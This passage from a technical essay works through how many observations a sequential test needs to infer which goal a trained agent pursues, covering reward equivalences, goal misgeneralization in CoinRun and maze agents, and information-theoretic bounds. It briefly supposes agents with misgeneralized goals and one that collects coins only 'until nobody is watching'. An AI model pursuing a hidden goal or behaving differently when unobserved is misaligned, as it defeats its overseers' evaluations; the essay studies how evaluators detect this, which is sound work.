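D(i||j) ≈ (β²/2) Var_i(δ).

The variance is over the actions that an agent with goal i takes. Two goals can be told apart only if they differ in the relative values of actions. If every action is worth one point more under goal j than under goal i, the variance is zero and the two goals predict the same behavior.

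For "coin" against "anything shiny", the approximation gives 0.0260 nats, and the exact value is 0.0283. The approximation is still usable for "coin" against "exit", where the goals are far apart. It gives 0.386 nats there, and the exact value is 0.439.

The divergence depends on the square of the difference in values, so halving that difference makes the test about four times as long. A goal halfway between "coin" and "anything shiny" on the scale of βQ would give the three actions probabilities of about 0.552, 0.247 and 0.201. Its divergence from the coin goal is 0.0068 nats, and separating the two takes about 840 trials instead of 202.

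An evaluator can also find a lower bound on the average number of choices a test needs without knowing the variance. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the divergence between two softmax rules is at most half the square of the largest difference between their exponents, after shifting one set of exponents by any constant. If βδ varies by r between the actions, the best shift reduces the largest difference to r/2, so the divergence is at most r²/8. When r = 0.2, the divergence is at most 0.005 nats, and a test with error probabilities of 1% needs at least 900 choices on average.

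A higher β makes an agent's choices less random, but this shortens the test only up to a point. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two objects. One goal values them at 1 and 0, the other at 0.9 and 0. At β = 2.4, the agent takes the better object 92% of the time, and a two-goal test with alpha = 0.01 needs about 2,000 choices. At β = 0.5 it needs about 16,000, because the choices are nearly random. At β = 10 it needs about 140,000, because the agent takes the better object almost every time whichever goal it has, and only its rare errors show how much more it values that object. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about pairwise comparisons: with Boltzmann noise the data show the sizes of the differences in value, but without noise they show only the order of the values.

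Because of this dependence on noise, a softmax model can correctly predict which object an agent will choose more often in nearly every pair and still give the wrong test length. Brown and Young's scores usually predicted the more frequent choice, but the divergence depends on the exact probability of each choice.

The square law also applies to whole episodes. The environment responds to an action the same way whatever the agent's goal, so only the agent's choices add evidence, and the divergence per episode is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to softmax choices, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. When two sets of weights are close, the divergence between the resulting episodes stays within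 constant factors of the squared difference in weights, with each kind of difference scaled by its effect on behavior. This holds for both D(i||j) and D(j||i), so the two are of similar size for close goals.

Estimating the weights directly, instead of choosing from a list of goals, would not avoid the need for more episodes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in an environment without chance events, no estimator's squared error can shrink faster than in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of episodes. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many episodes.

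### Goals that differ only in rare situations

Two goals can also agree in almost every situation and differ sharply in a few. Suppose the coin, the exit and the guard's blind spot usually lie in the same direction, so that the three original goals predict the same behavior. In a fraction p of episodes they lie in different directions, and the agent faces the choice described earlier. The other episodes add nothing to the log-likelihood ratio, so the divergence per episode is p times its value in the episodes where the directions differ.

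With p = 0.01, the 0.439 nats per informative choice become 0.00439 nats per episode. At the three-goal threshold of 5.298, the first-order expected sample size is about 1,200 episodes. The true average is closer to 1,500, because the test still requires about 15 informative choices and each takes about 100 episodes to occur. The evaluator may see no evidence for a long time, since there is a 37% chance that the situation has not occurred after 100 episodes.

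Shrinking the difference in value between two goals lengthens the test more than making the situation that separates them rarer. If the situation becomes ten times as rare, the test takes ten times as long, but if the difference becomes ten times as small, the test takes about a hundred times as long. Two goals that differ by one point in 1% of episodes are therefore much easier to tell apart than two that differ by a hundredth of a point in every episode, although the average difference is the same.

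The calculation assumes that the situation occurs equally often under every goal. If the agent can cause the situation, and only one of the goals would lead it to do so, the frequency of the situation is also evidence.

With rare actions, unlike rare situations, the number of trials needed can depend heavily on which goal is true. Suppose one goal leads an agent to take a forbidden action in 5% of trials, and a rival goal in only 0.1%. The divergence is 0.148 nats if the first goal is true and 0.046 nats if the second is. In a two-goal test with alpha = 0.01, the formula gives 31 trials and 99 trials respectively. Overshoot raises the first figure to over 40, because a single forbidden action makes the first goal at most 50 times as likely as the second, and the test requires a ratio of 100. Clearing a harmless agent still takes about twice as many trials as catching a harmful one, since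 each trial without the forbidden action is only weak evidence that the agent rarely takes it.

### Rewards that imply the same behavior

Some reward functions that look quite different have a divergence of exactly zero. In the standard example, one reward function gives an agent 10 points for reaching a coin. Another gives the same 10 points, plus one point for every step toward the coin, and deducts one for every step away. If every episode ends at the coin, the extra points add up to the starting distance whichever route the agent takes, so the agent has no reason to act differently under the second reward.

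Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. The same policies remain optimal. Over an episode the added terms cancel, except for the potential at the start. The value of every action in state s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the variance in the softmax formula is zero as well.

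The potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. If episodes could also end at the exit, the step-by-step points would favor finishing near the coin, and the two rewards might lead to different behavior. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other kind of change can alter the best policy in some environment.

Skalse and colleagues list every change to the reward that leaves a softmax agent's policy the same when β is known. Besides potential-based shaping, the evaluator can move reward between an action's possible outcomes, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Suppose a box contains a coin half the time and a gem half the time. An agent that values each at one point and an agent that values the coin at two points and the gem at zero will be equally keen to open it. If the agent always acts optimally, the set of equivalent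 rewards is much larger, because the evaluator can't detect any change that leaves the same actions best in every state.

When β is unknown, an evaluator also can't infer the size of the rewards from an agent's choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travelers' preferences from their choices, points out that doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities the same. An agent that cares strongly but chooses carelessly can therefore look the same as one that cares little but chooses carefully.

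Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write out every reward that would produce a given softmax policy π when rewards depend on the state and action:

R(s, a) = f(s) + (1/β) ln π(a|s) − γ E[f(s′)],

where f is any function of the state. In a game with a thousand states, an infinitely long record would thus still leave a thousand numbers undetermined. With f = 0, the reward for each action is just a multiple of the logarithm of its probability. Every softmax policy is therefore ideal for some reward function, including one that amounts to "behave as you already do". Belomestny and colleagues pick out a single member of the family by a least-squares rule, but they present this as choosing a representative, and do not suggest that it recovers the agent's own reward.

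An agent's beliefs can also make its candidate goals hard to tell apart. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an agent's model of the world, as well as its rewards, can be inferred from its behavior. An agent that wants coins and believes they are always at the right-hand end of a level may run to the end just like an agent that only wants to get there. The evaluator can derive definite predictions from a candidate goal only if they also specify what the agent believes.

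### Goals that coincide on the training levels

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ambiguity, following earlier work on inferring rewards from behavior. "Representational" ambiguity comes from changes to the reward, such as rescaling, that leave the ranking of policies the same. "Experimental" ambiguity comes from a limited choice of situations, and the goals would lead to different behavior in others. In the coin-in-a-box example, a new kind of box would separate the two goals.

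CoinRun is a case of the experimental kind, with zero divergence between "collect the coin" and "reach the end" on the training levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this 2021 experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that such ambiguity makes failure possible whenever, in some situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. Training can then produce an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal everywhere and therefore fails at the intended goal in that situation. The proof does not show that such an agent is likely.

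Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior on the test levels. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level later collected coins placed anywhere.

Later work found that a few exceptions are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. Under standard training, the agent kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. In another set of mazes, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1% of mazes were enough to teach the agent to look for the cheese itself.

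These shares also determine how long an evaluator must watch if the test levels come from the same mixture as the training levels. With the divergence and threshold of the three-goal example, a share of one in a thousand means about 12,000 episodes. A small share also allows the wrong goal to survive training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can count as good enough if the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates. An evaluator will therefore seldom see the levels where a test is most needed by chance. If the evaluator can find them in the logs from the end of training, or build them on purpose, about a dozen may be enough.

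A level that gives no training signal against the wrong goal can still provide evidence about it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. The right goal may also have other optimal policies. Arghal and colleagues built such a level for their language model, with two equally short paths to the goal square and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Suppose an agent with no interest in keys would take each path half the time, and an agent with a rival goal that values keys would pick up the key at the observed rate. The divergence is then 0.061 nats, and a two-goal test needs about 75 runs. This assumes that an agent with no interest in keys chooses evenly between the paths. A trained network may favor one of two equally good paths for reasons unrelated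 to its goal, so the evaluator should measure its preference on the same grid without the key.

### A test that cannot stop correctly

If "collect the coin" and "reach the end" have identical predictions, their log-likelihood ratio is zero after every observation. The pairwise test can't accept either goal, because accepting one requires its log-likelihood to exceed the other's by the threshold a. When one of the two is true, the test can stop only by wrongly accepting a third goal. The error bound still holds, so this happens with probability below alpha. With alpha = 0.01, the test therefore runs forever in more than 99% of such cases.

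The posterior test can't accept either goal if their priors are equal, but it may accept one if the priors are unequal, even though the observations never change the ratio of the two goals' probabilities. If the evaluator initially thinks "collect the coin" is 99 times as likely as "reach the end", the posterior probability of "collect the coin" approaches 99% as the probabilities of the other goals approach zero, and passes a threshold of 98%. The test then accepts "collect the coin" with high confidence, whichever of the two goals is true.

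The divergences depend only on the candidate goals and the test situations, so the evaluator can calculate all of them before the first trial. Four goals have twelve divergences, counting both directions. If any divergence D is zero, or so small that a/D exceeds the budget, the evaluator needs to change the test situations or the question.

### Merging goals and reporting survivors

The simplest change is to treat goals with identical predictions as one. In *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) recommend this for hypotheses that no available experiment can separate. A tester who insists on naming one member of such a group has to pick at random, so the error probability stays above a fixed level however long the test runs. If the group has two equally likely members and one of them is true,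 the error probability is at least one half.

Goals that are merely similar can share a group too. Suppose the evaluator merges "coin" and "anything shiny", and accepts the group once either member leads both the exit and the guard goals by a. To accept the exit goal, the test still requires it to lead both members of the group as well as the guard goal, and likewise for the guard goal. The threshold of ln 300 still keeps the total error below 1%, since an agent that wants to avoid the guard can still cause only three wrong acceptances: coin, shiny or exit. The first-order expected sample sizes become:

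| True goal | Four separate goals | Coin and shiny merged |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | 202 | 13 |
| Collect anything shiny | 187 | 23 |
| Reach the exit | 25 | 25 |
| Avoid the guard | 14 | 14 |

Whether the merger is acceptable depends on how the evaluator will use the answer. Skalse and colleagues group rewards that produce the same data, and treat the ambiguity as harmless if the rewards within each group would be equally acceptable in use. "Coin" and "anything shiny" may both be harmless, but a group that contains "collect the coin" and "collect the coin until nobody is watching" is useless for a safety decision, even if the test accepts it quickly and correctly.

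Merging two candidate goals may be safe in one environment but not in another. If every box contains a gem, the two agents that were equally keen to open the box no longer expect the same reward, because one still expects a point and the other expects nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards may depend on the outcome of an action, two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and yet differ by any amount in a second, wherever the second environment responds to actions differently.

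Merging similar goals has another difficulty, because two goals can each be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose the list also contains "go to the nearest object", with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its divergence from "anything shiny" is about as small as that between "coin" and "anything shiny". But the divergence of "coin" from "nearest object" is 0.105 nats, nearly four times as large, as the square law would suggest for twice the distance. If the evaluator merges every close pair, a chain of small steps can put very different goals into one group. Vershinin and colleagues also cluster hypotheses by closeness. They show that for a family of distributions with a single parameter, their method forms clusters that are unbroken ranges of that parameter, but a list of goals usually has no such natural order.

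Instead of forming groups, the evaluator can set a smallest divergence worth detecting and no longer require the accepted goal to beat rivals closer than that. This minimum serves the same purpose as the zones of indifference in Sobel and Wald's test. The verdict becomes "this goal, or one too similar to matter", and the error bound still covers every rival outside that range. The evaluator can choose the minimum based on the trial budget. With a threshold of 5.704 and 500 trials available, an average run fits the budget if the divergence is at least 0.0114 nats. For 95% of runs to fit, the divergence must be at least about 0.0245 nats. "Anything shiny" is 0.0283 nats from the coin goal, just far enough to keep as a separate goal.

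The evaluator can stop at any time and report the surviving goals, without deciding in advance which differences between goals matter. A goal is removed as soon as any other goal's log-likelihood exceeds its own by a = ln[(M − 1)/alpha]. The true goal survives with probability at least 1 − alpha, even though the evaluator checks after every trial. This follows from a bound on likelihood ratios that holds over all times at once, which Balsubramani proves in a more general form.

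On the invented record with four goals, the test eliminates "avoid the guard" at trial 11. At trial 15, the coin goal is 243 times as likely as "reach the exit", short of the 300 needed to eliminate the exit goal. One more trip to the coin would eliminate it and leave "coin" and "anything shiny". An evaluator who regards both as harmless could stop there.

If the goals that the test hasn't ruled out include a harmful one, the evaluator can still work out what each goal would lead the agent to do after deployment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* takes this approach and examines which actions remain possible given what the observer doesn't know about the agent's model of the world. The remaining uncertainty is harmless in situations where all the remaining goals predict the same safe action, and the evaluator can use a situation where their predictions differ to tell them apart.

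## How a longer list of goals lengthens the test

"Collect anything shiny" slowed the test so much because it resembled a goal already on the list. A new goal that resembles none of the others slows it much less, since the rival nearest the true goal largely determines how long the test takes. But even distant goals raise the threshold, and a longer list is more likely to contain several rivals equally near the true goal. If the range of possible behavior is limited, a long list can also leave every goal with a close neighbor, which usually lengthens the test more than the other effects do.

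### The threshold rises slowly

The pairwise test's standard threshold, ln[(M − 1)/alpha], grows by only 2.3 nats when the number of rivals grows tenfold. For alpha = 0.01 it is 5.3 nats with three goals, 6.8 with ten, 9.2 with a hundred and 11.5 with a thousand. In the coin example each trial yields 0.439 nats. Adding 997 goals would raise the first-order expected sample size from 12 trials to 26, if the agent had enough kinds of action for the new goals to be as easy to rule out as "reach the exit".

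The same threshold appears in procedures that remove hypotheses during the test. Vershinin and colleagues do this by applying Armitage's test repeatedly. For a given list, the expected number of samples then grows in proportion to ln(1/alpha).

When the list has a structure, the evaluator may not need a threshold based on its full length. Suppose the evaluator describes an agent by 20 yes-or-no traits, such as whether it values coins or avoids guards, and each observation gives one independent trial per trait. There are 2^20 possible combinations, just over a million, and the standard threshold is 18.5 nats. Liu and Song analyze a rule that stops once the evidence on every trait has reached a threshold b, in either direction, and then accepts the favored answer for each trait. The verdict is wrong if any of the 20 answers is wrong, and each answer has a probability of at most e^(−b) of being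 wrong. The evaluator can therefore set b = ln(20/alpha), which is 7.6 nats.

The posterior test's threshold does not depend on the number of goals. An evaluator who permits an average error of 1% can require a posterior probability of 99%, whether the list has three goals or a thousand. A longer list can still lengthen the test, because the odds against the leading goal are a sum over all its rivals, and many small terms can add up to a large total. If most rivals are much less probable than the leading goal, their terms are negligible and the test takes hardly any longer.

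### Several rivals at the same distance

In the coin example, reaching a lead of five counts took 12.4 trials on average against one rival and about 15 against two. The lead over each rival grows by an average of 0.4 per trial, so the average lead reaches 5 after 12.5 trials. Individual leads vary around that average. They share much of this variation because a trip to the coin raises both, but chance also determines whether the other trips go to the exit or avoid the guard, so the two leads can differ. After 12.5 trials, the smaller lead is on average 0.89 below 5. Making up the difference takes about 2.2 more trials, for a total of 14.7.

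The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose that r rivals all have the same divergence D from the true goal, and every other rival is farther away. After n observations, each of the r log-likelihood ratios is near nD, with a random deviation of order √n. By the central limit theorem, the deviations are approximately normal. The test has to wait for the smallest ratio, which belongs to whichever rival has had the most luck. On average it is about h√n below nD, where h is the expected maximum of r normal variables with mean zero. Their variances and covariances are those of the log-likelihood ratios gained in one observation. The smallest ratio therefore reaches the threshold a when

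nD = a + h√n.

Replacing √n on the right by its first-order value, √(a/D), gives

E_i[T] ≈ a/D + h√a / D^(3/2).

With only one nearest rival, h is zero and the second term disappears. With two or more, the second term grows as the permitted error shrinks, though more slowly than the first term.

Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli gave a more detailed formula in Theorem 3.3 of their second paper, published in 2000. Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2012), in *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses*, give a version of it for a closely related problem. In the notation used here, it is

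D E_i[T] = a + h√(a/D + h²/(4D²)) + h²/(2D) + κ + C + o(1).

Here κ is the average overshoot, C is a constant that depends mainly on how far the steps depart from a normal distribution, and o(1) is an error that tends to zero. Solving nD = a + h√n for nD gives exactly the same terms in h.

That level of detail may not be justified. Liu and Song call the applicability of Theorem 3.3 "questionable" because it relies on a result from renewal theory that needs a regularity condition. They show that tied rivals violate this condition. They prove the square-root term for several independent streams of data using a different branch of the theory. The remaining error in their formula grows at most slightly faster than the fourth root of ln(1/alpha). It seems to stay bounded in their simulations, but nobody has proved this.

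We can check the formulas against Novikov's exact calculations. When the true success rate was 0.4 and the other candidates were 0.3 and 0.5, the pairwise test with a threshold of ln 200 took 372.4 observations on average. Dividing the threshold by the divergence from the nearest rival gives only 263. The two rivals' divergences are nearly equal, and if we treat both as equal to their average, the square-root formula gives about 370. The additional terms of Theorem 3.3 would raise this to about 400, which is too high, but yes-or-no data do not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

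### Four equidistant signals

Baum and Veeravalli's 1994 paper includes a simulation of the posterior test with four signals that are all equally far apart. At an error probability of 1%, the first-order formula gives 34.5 observations, the simulated average was 55.0, and the best fixed-size test needs 114. The sequential test used about half as many observations as the fixed-size test, whereas the first-order formula predicts a saving of 70%.

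The formula's figure is for signals half a standard deviation apart, which gives a divergence D of 0.125 nats. Each signal has three tied rivals. For equidistant signals in normal noise, h is √D times the expected maximum of r independent standard normal variables, which is 0.846 for three variables. The square-root term then adds 14 observations, raising the prediction to 48.6, and overshoot adds another two or three. Most of the remaining gap comes from the posterior test adding up the odds of all three rivals, so that it also takes longer when two of them are close behind the leader.

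The table below shows how much ties can matter in longer lists of equidistant signals. It uses the same divergence of 0.125 nats and the pairwise test's standard threshold for alpha = 0.01. The last column comes from solving nD = a + h√n directly, which is more accurate for long lists because the maximum of many normal variables varies little from one run to the next.

| Number of goals | Threshold (nats) | Threshold ÷ divergence | Estimate with ties |
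|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 37 | 37 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 42 | 54 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 46 | 65 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 54 | 95 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 74 | 164 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 92 | 232 |

Going from two goals to a thousand adds about 195 observations, 55 from the higher threshold and 140 from the ties. The expected maximum of r independent standard normal variables grows roughly like √(2 ln r), so each further tied rival adds fewer observations than the one before.

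With so many tied rivals, the pairwise test's standard threshold is far stricter than necessary. The posterior test compares the leader with the rivals' actual total and would need roughly 160 observations instead of 232. Its average error is still at most 1%, and so is its error for each signal, because the signals are interchangeable. A pairwise test with a threshold tuned by simulation could save a similar number of observations. The choice of test matters much less for a short list.

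Liu and Song study a case where ties lengthen the test even more. They simulate 20 independent data streams, any of which could contain a signal, though none does. The true hypothesis then has 20 equally near rivals, each being that one particular stream alone contains a signal. Because the evidence about different streams shares no random variation, the square-root term is √2 times as large as for equidistant signals. It is larger than the first-order term until the permitted error falls below about one in a thousand. In the simulations, the second-order formula was far more accurate than the first-order one, and it seemed to work better with 20 streams than with 50.

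Two theorems show that, in the settings they cover, even the best possible test cannot avoid the delay caused by ties. Fellouris and Tartakovsky found that their tests exceeded the usual lower bound by a bounded amount if there was a single nearest rival, but they could prove only first-order optimality if there were several. That lower bound is derived from one rival at a time, so it contains no square-root term. Liu and Song's theorem shows that in their setting the smallest achievable expected sample size does contain this term. Lorden's theorem leads to the same conclusion for independent observations from a fixed list of goals. The gap between the pairwise test and the best possible test tends to zero, so a delay that grows without limit in one must also be present in the other.

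In a list of a thousand goals, the 999 rivals are rarely all equally close to the true goal. If the goals differ only in a single success rate, the true one has at most two nearest neighbors, one on each side. If there are three kinds of action, their probabilities add up to 1, so each goal is a point in a plane. At most six rivals can then surround the true goal at the same small distance without being closer to one another than to it. Many rivals can be equally close only if the record captures many different aspects of behavior.

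### More goals in the same range

A record that captures only a few aspects of behavior leads to a worse problem. Suppose each candidate goal predicts a different success rate at some task, the rates are evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, and the true rate is 0.5. The first-order expected sample sizes for alpha = 0.01 are:

| Number of goals | Spacing | Divergence from nearest rival (nats) | Threshold (nats) | Expected sample size |
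|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.511 | 5.30 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0872 | 5.99 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0204 | 6.68 | 327 |
| 17 | 0.05 | 0.00503 | 7.38 | 1,470 |
| 33 | 0.025 | 0.00125 | 8.07 | 6,450 |

Going from five goals to nine halves the spacing between them. For similar goals, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the spacing, so it falls to about a quarter. The threshold rises by only 12%, so nearly all of the increase from 69 to 327 observations comes from the closer spacing. The true rate also has two equally near neighbors, and including the square-root term for this raises the figures to about 101 and 471.

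The best case is a list of goals with evenly spaced success rates. If the success rates of nine goals fall at random between 0.1 and 0.9, the smallest gap between any two averages 0.01, a tenth of the gap under even spacing. If the true goal is one of that pair, the test takes about a hundred times as long as with even spacing. The test may still be quick when another goal is the true one, so a trial run on an agent with a known, distinctive goal can give a false impression of how long the test usually takes.

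Crowding is less severe when goals can differ in more ways. Suppose the predicted behaviors are spread evenly over a region with d dimensions. A line of length 1 has room for M points about 1/M apart, but in a square they can be about 1/√M apart, and in d dimensions about M^(−1/d) apart. By the same square law, the first-order expected sample size grows roughly as

M^(2/d) × ln[(M − 1)/alpha].

If we ignore the logarithm, doubling the number of goals makes the test four times as long in one dimension, twice as long in two, and 1.4 times as long in four. With a hundred times as many goals, the test takes 10,000 times as long in one dimension but only 2.5 times as long in ten.

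An evaluator can therefore greatly reduce the number of observations needed by recording a second aspect of behavior. Suppose there are 81 candidate goals. If they differ only in one success rate, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, a test takes about 45,000 observations when the true rate is the middle one. If the goals instead predict two separate rates, such as how often the agent collects a coin in one kind of trial and how often it avoids the guard in another, they can form a 9 × 9 grid. The first-order estimate is then 440 observations, each consisting of one trial of each kind. The reduction is this large only because the goals differ widely in both rates. If the two rates always rise and fall together, the goals still lie on a line, and the second kind of trial reduces the number of observations only modestly.

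With three kinds of action, goals can vary in two dimensions. In the coin example, each goal gave every action a probability of at least 0.2. A triangular grid with steps of about 0.0095 fits 946 goals into that range. The goal at the center gives each action a probability of one third, and its divergence from each of its six nearest neighbors is only 0.00027 nats. The first-order estimate of the test's length is about 42,000 trials, and accounting for the six-way tie raises the estimate to about 63,000.

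All of these increases arise because the test must separate the crowded goals from one another. Fellouris and Tartakovsky study a problem in which all hypotheses but one lead to the same verdict. They suggest using a finite list of alternatives to approximate a continuous range, which loses some efficiency when the true value lies between two entries. Adding entries to the range reduces that loss without any penalty for crowding, because the test never has to decide between neighboring alternatives. The new entries must still be far enough from the one hypothesis that leads to a different verdict.

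Fellouris and Tartakovsky's version of the likelihood ratio test suits an evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent has the intended goal or one of several bad ones. Suppose there are ten bad goals, the divergence between any two of the eleven goals is 0.125 nats, and the evaluator permits a 1% error rate in each direction. The test rejects the intended goal as soon as any bad goal is 1,000 times as likely, and accepts it once it is 100 times as likely as every bad goal. The threshold for rejection is higher because any of the ten bad goals could cause a false alarm.

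This test takes about 55 observations if the agent has a bad goal and about 74 if it has the intended goal, because in the second case the test must rule out all ten other goals. Finding out which of the eleven goals the agent has would take about 98 observations on average.

### A limit on what any test can learn

The calculations so far describe particular tests, but Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, gives a minimum length for any test, based on how much uncertainty about the goal the test must remove. The evaluator's uncertainty is measured by the entropy −Σ q_i ln q_i, where q_i is the current probability of goal i. If all M goals are equally likely at the start, this entropy is ln M.

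When the test stops, its verdict is wrong with probability at most alpha. Two things may still be uncertain. One is whether the verdict is right, which contributes at most

H(alpha) = −alpha ln alpha − (1 − alpha) ln(1 − alpha).

If it is wrong, the evaluator also doesn't know which of the other M − 1 goals is true. That contributes at most ln(M − 1), but only in the fraction alpha of cases where the verdict is wrong. On average, the observations must therefore remove at least

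ln M − H(alpha) − alpha ln(M − 1)

nats of uncertainty. With a thousand goals and alpha = 0.01, that is 6.78 nats, or 98% of the initial 6.91.

The next step is to limit how much uncertainty one observation can remove. Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, use the relevant quantity in the problem of working out which of M known language models is behind an interface. If the current probabilities are q_i, the expected information gain from the next observation is

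I(q) = Σ_i q_i D(p_i || p̄), where p̄ = Σ_j q_j p_j.

The distribution p̄ is the evaluator's own prediction of the next action, averaged over the goals. An observation is informative to the extent that the individual goals' predictions differ from this average. Let I_max be the largest value of I(q) for any set of probabilities q. Each observation removes at most I_max on average, whatever has happened before, so the argument behind Wald's identity gives

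E[T] ≥ [ln M − H(alpha) − alpha ln(M − 1)] / I_max,

where the expected sample size is averaged over the M goals. If alpha is fixed and small, the minimum grows essentially in proportion to ln M divided by the information per observation.

For the thousand equidistant signals, I_max is just under half the divergence between two signals, or about 0.0625 nats, so any test with a 1% error must average at least about 109 observations. The older lower bound, based on the nearest rival, is only 36. The posterior test's estimated 160 observations are therefore much closer to the best possible than a comparison with the older bound would imply.

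In a crowded list, the nearest-rival bound is larger than the bound from Fano's inequality. If every goal gives each of three actions a probability of at least 0.2, a trial can yield at most 0.148 nats. For the 946 goals on the triangular grid, Fano's inequality requires only about 45 trials, while the nearest-rival bound requires 16,500 when the central goal is true. The test quickly removes much of the initial uncertainty by finding roughly where the agent is in the triangle, and almost all of the remaining trials are spent distinguishing close neighbors. An evaluator should calculate both bounds and plan for at least the larger.

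At best, the test's length grows logarithmically with M, and some proven guarantees are much weaker. Das and Gupta's guarantee grows at least in proportion to M − 1 because their procedure collects new data for each comparison between two candidates. The pairwise test avoids this by using every observation for all pairs.

### Why the two kinds of theorem agree

The first-order formula gives 37 observations for the thousand signals, but no test can average fewer than 109. The discrepancy arises because the optimality theorems keep M fixed and let alpha tend to zero. As alpha shrinks, the evidence needed to confirm the answer, ln(1/alpha), grows without limit, and the time spent finding a likely answer among the M goals becomes negligible in comparison. In the Fano bound, alpha is fixed and M grows, so finding the likely answer takes most of the time.

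Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, criticize the classical theory for considering only the first limit. They measure how fast a test acquires information by the ratio of ln M to the expected number of observations. A test can be asymptotically optimal as errors become rare and still have a proven rate of zero by this measure. They build on work by Burnashev, who studied how many uses of a noisy channel are needed to send one of M messages when the sender gets feedback. His lower bound has two main terms, which in the notation used here are approximately

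ln M / I_max + ln(1/alpha) / D_max,

where D_max is the largest divergence between two hypotheses. The first term is the time needed to find the likely answer, and the second is the time needed to confirm it. Naghshvar and Javidi extend the bound to sequential testing. For the thousand signals, the two terms are about 110 and 37 observations, and their sum of 147 is not far below the posterior test's 160.

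The longer the list of goals, the smaller alpha must be before the first-order formula is a good guide. With two goals and no overshoot, the formula is accurate to within a few percent at an error rate of 1%. For three equidistant signals, the estimate with ties comes within 10% of the formula only when alpha is about 10^(−21). For a thousand signals, alpha would have to be about 10^(−560). The theorem is correct for every fixed list, but no evaluator will work with error rates this small.

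A proof that a test stays within a bounded number of observations of the optimum can have the same weakness. Liu and Song prove such a bound for their rule, but its size depends on the number of hypotheses. With 20 streams, which give about a million hypotheses, the bound is more than 40 trillion observations above the optimum. Their simulations show no excess close to that size. Their analysis keeps the number of streams fixed, so the theorem doesn't establish how the excess changes as the list of hypotheses grows, and they leave that question to future work.

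### The computing cost

The pairwise test needs only one running sum per goal, so a list of a thousand goals requires a thousand updates after each observation, even though it contains 499,500 pairs. If all pairs share a single threshold, the computer only has to find the two largest sums to check whether to stop. If the thresholds differ between pairs but are all positive, only the leading goal can be accepted, so the computer checks only that goal's 999 margins. In both cases, the work per observation is proportional to the number of goals.

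Eliminating each goal once it trails another by the standard threshold reduces computation further. With nine success rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and a true rate of 0.5, the two outermost rates drop out after about 13 observations, the next two after 30 and the next two after 77, leaving three for the rest of the 327 observations. The computer makes about 1,200 updates instead of 2,900.

The structure of a list can save much more computation. With 20 independent yes-or-no traits, tracking a log-likelihood for each combination would require more than a million sums. The rule that Liu and Song analyze needs only 20, one for each trait, because the evidence about one trait doesn't depend on the others. This works only if the traits affect behavior separately. If an agent avoids the guard only when it is carrying a coin, the evaluator has to model the combination.

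For a trained agent, updating the sums usually takes the least computation. Before the test begins, the evaluator needs the action probabilities under each goal. Orseau and colleagues compute them by solving a separate planning problem for every goal. When the candidates are language models, the evaluator must estimate the probabilities from samples, and Das and Gupta draw a separate batch for each combination of candidate and evaluation. In both cases, the work grows at least in proportion to M and must be done even for goals that the test will rule out after a few observations.

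## Choosing situations that separate the goals

So far the evaluator has taken the test situations as given. An evaluator who builds the levels can instead choose each one in light of what the agent has already done. The standard rule for this choice comes from *Sequential Design of Experiments* by Herman Chernoff (1959, reprinted in 1992). The paper opens with a scientist whose first experiments are tentative, and whose idea of the underlying theory becomes more definite as data come in. Chernoff's rule takes the current best guess and looks for the evidence that would confirm it fastest:

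1. After each observation, find the goal with the highest likelihood.
2. Draw the next situation at random, from the mixture of situations that gives this leader the highest divergence from its nearest rival.
3. Stop and accept the leader once its log-likelihood ratio over every rival reaches the threshold a.

Chernoff's result covered choices between two groups of hypotheses. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli, 2012) credits a 1960 dissertation by Bessler with extending it to choices among more than two options. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended Chernoff's results in another direction, to infinitely many possibilities.

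### One mixture for each goal

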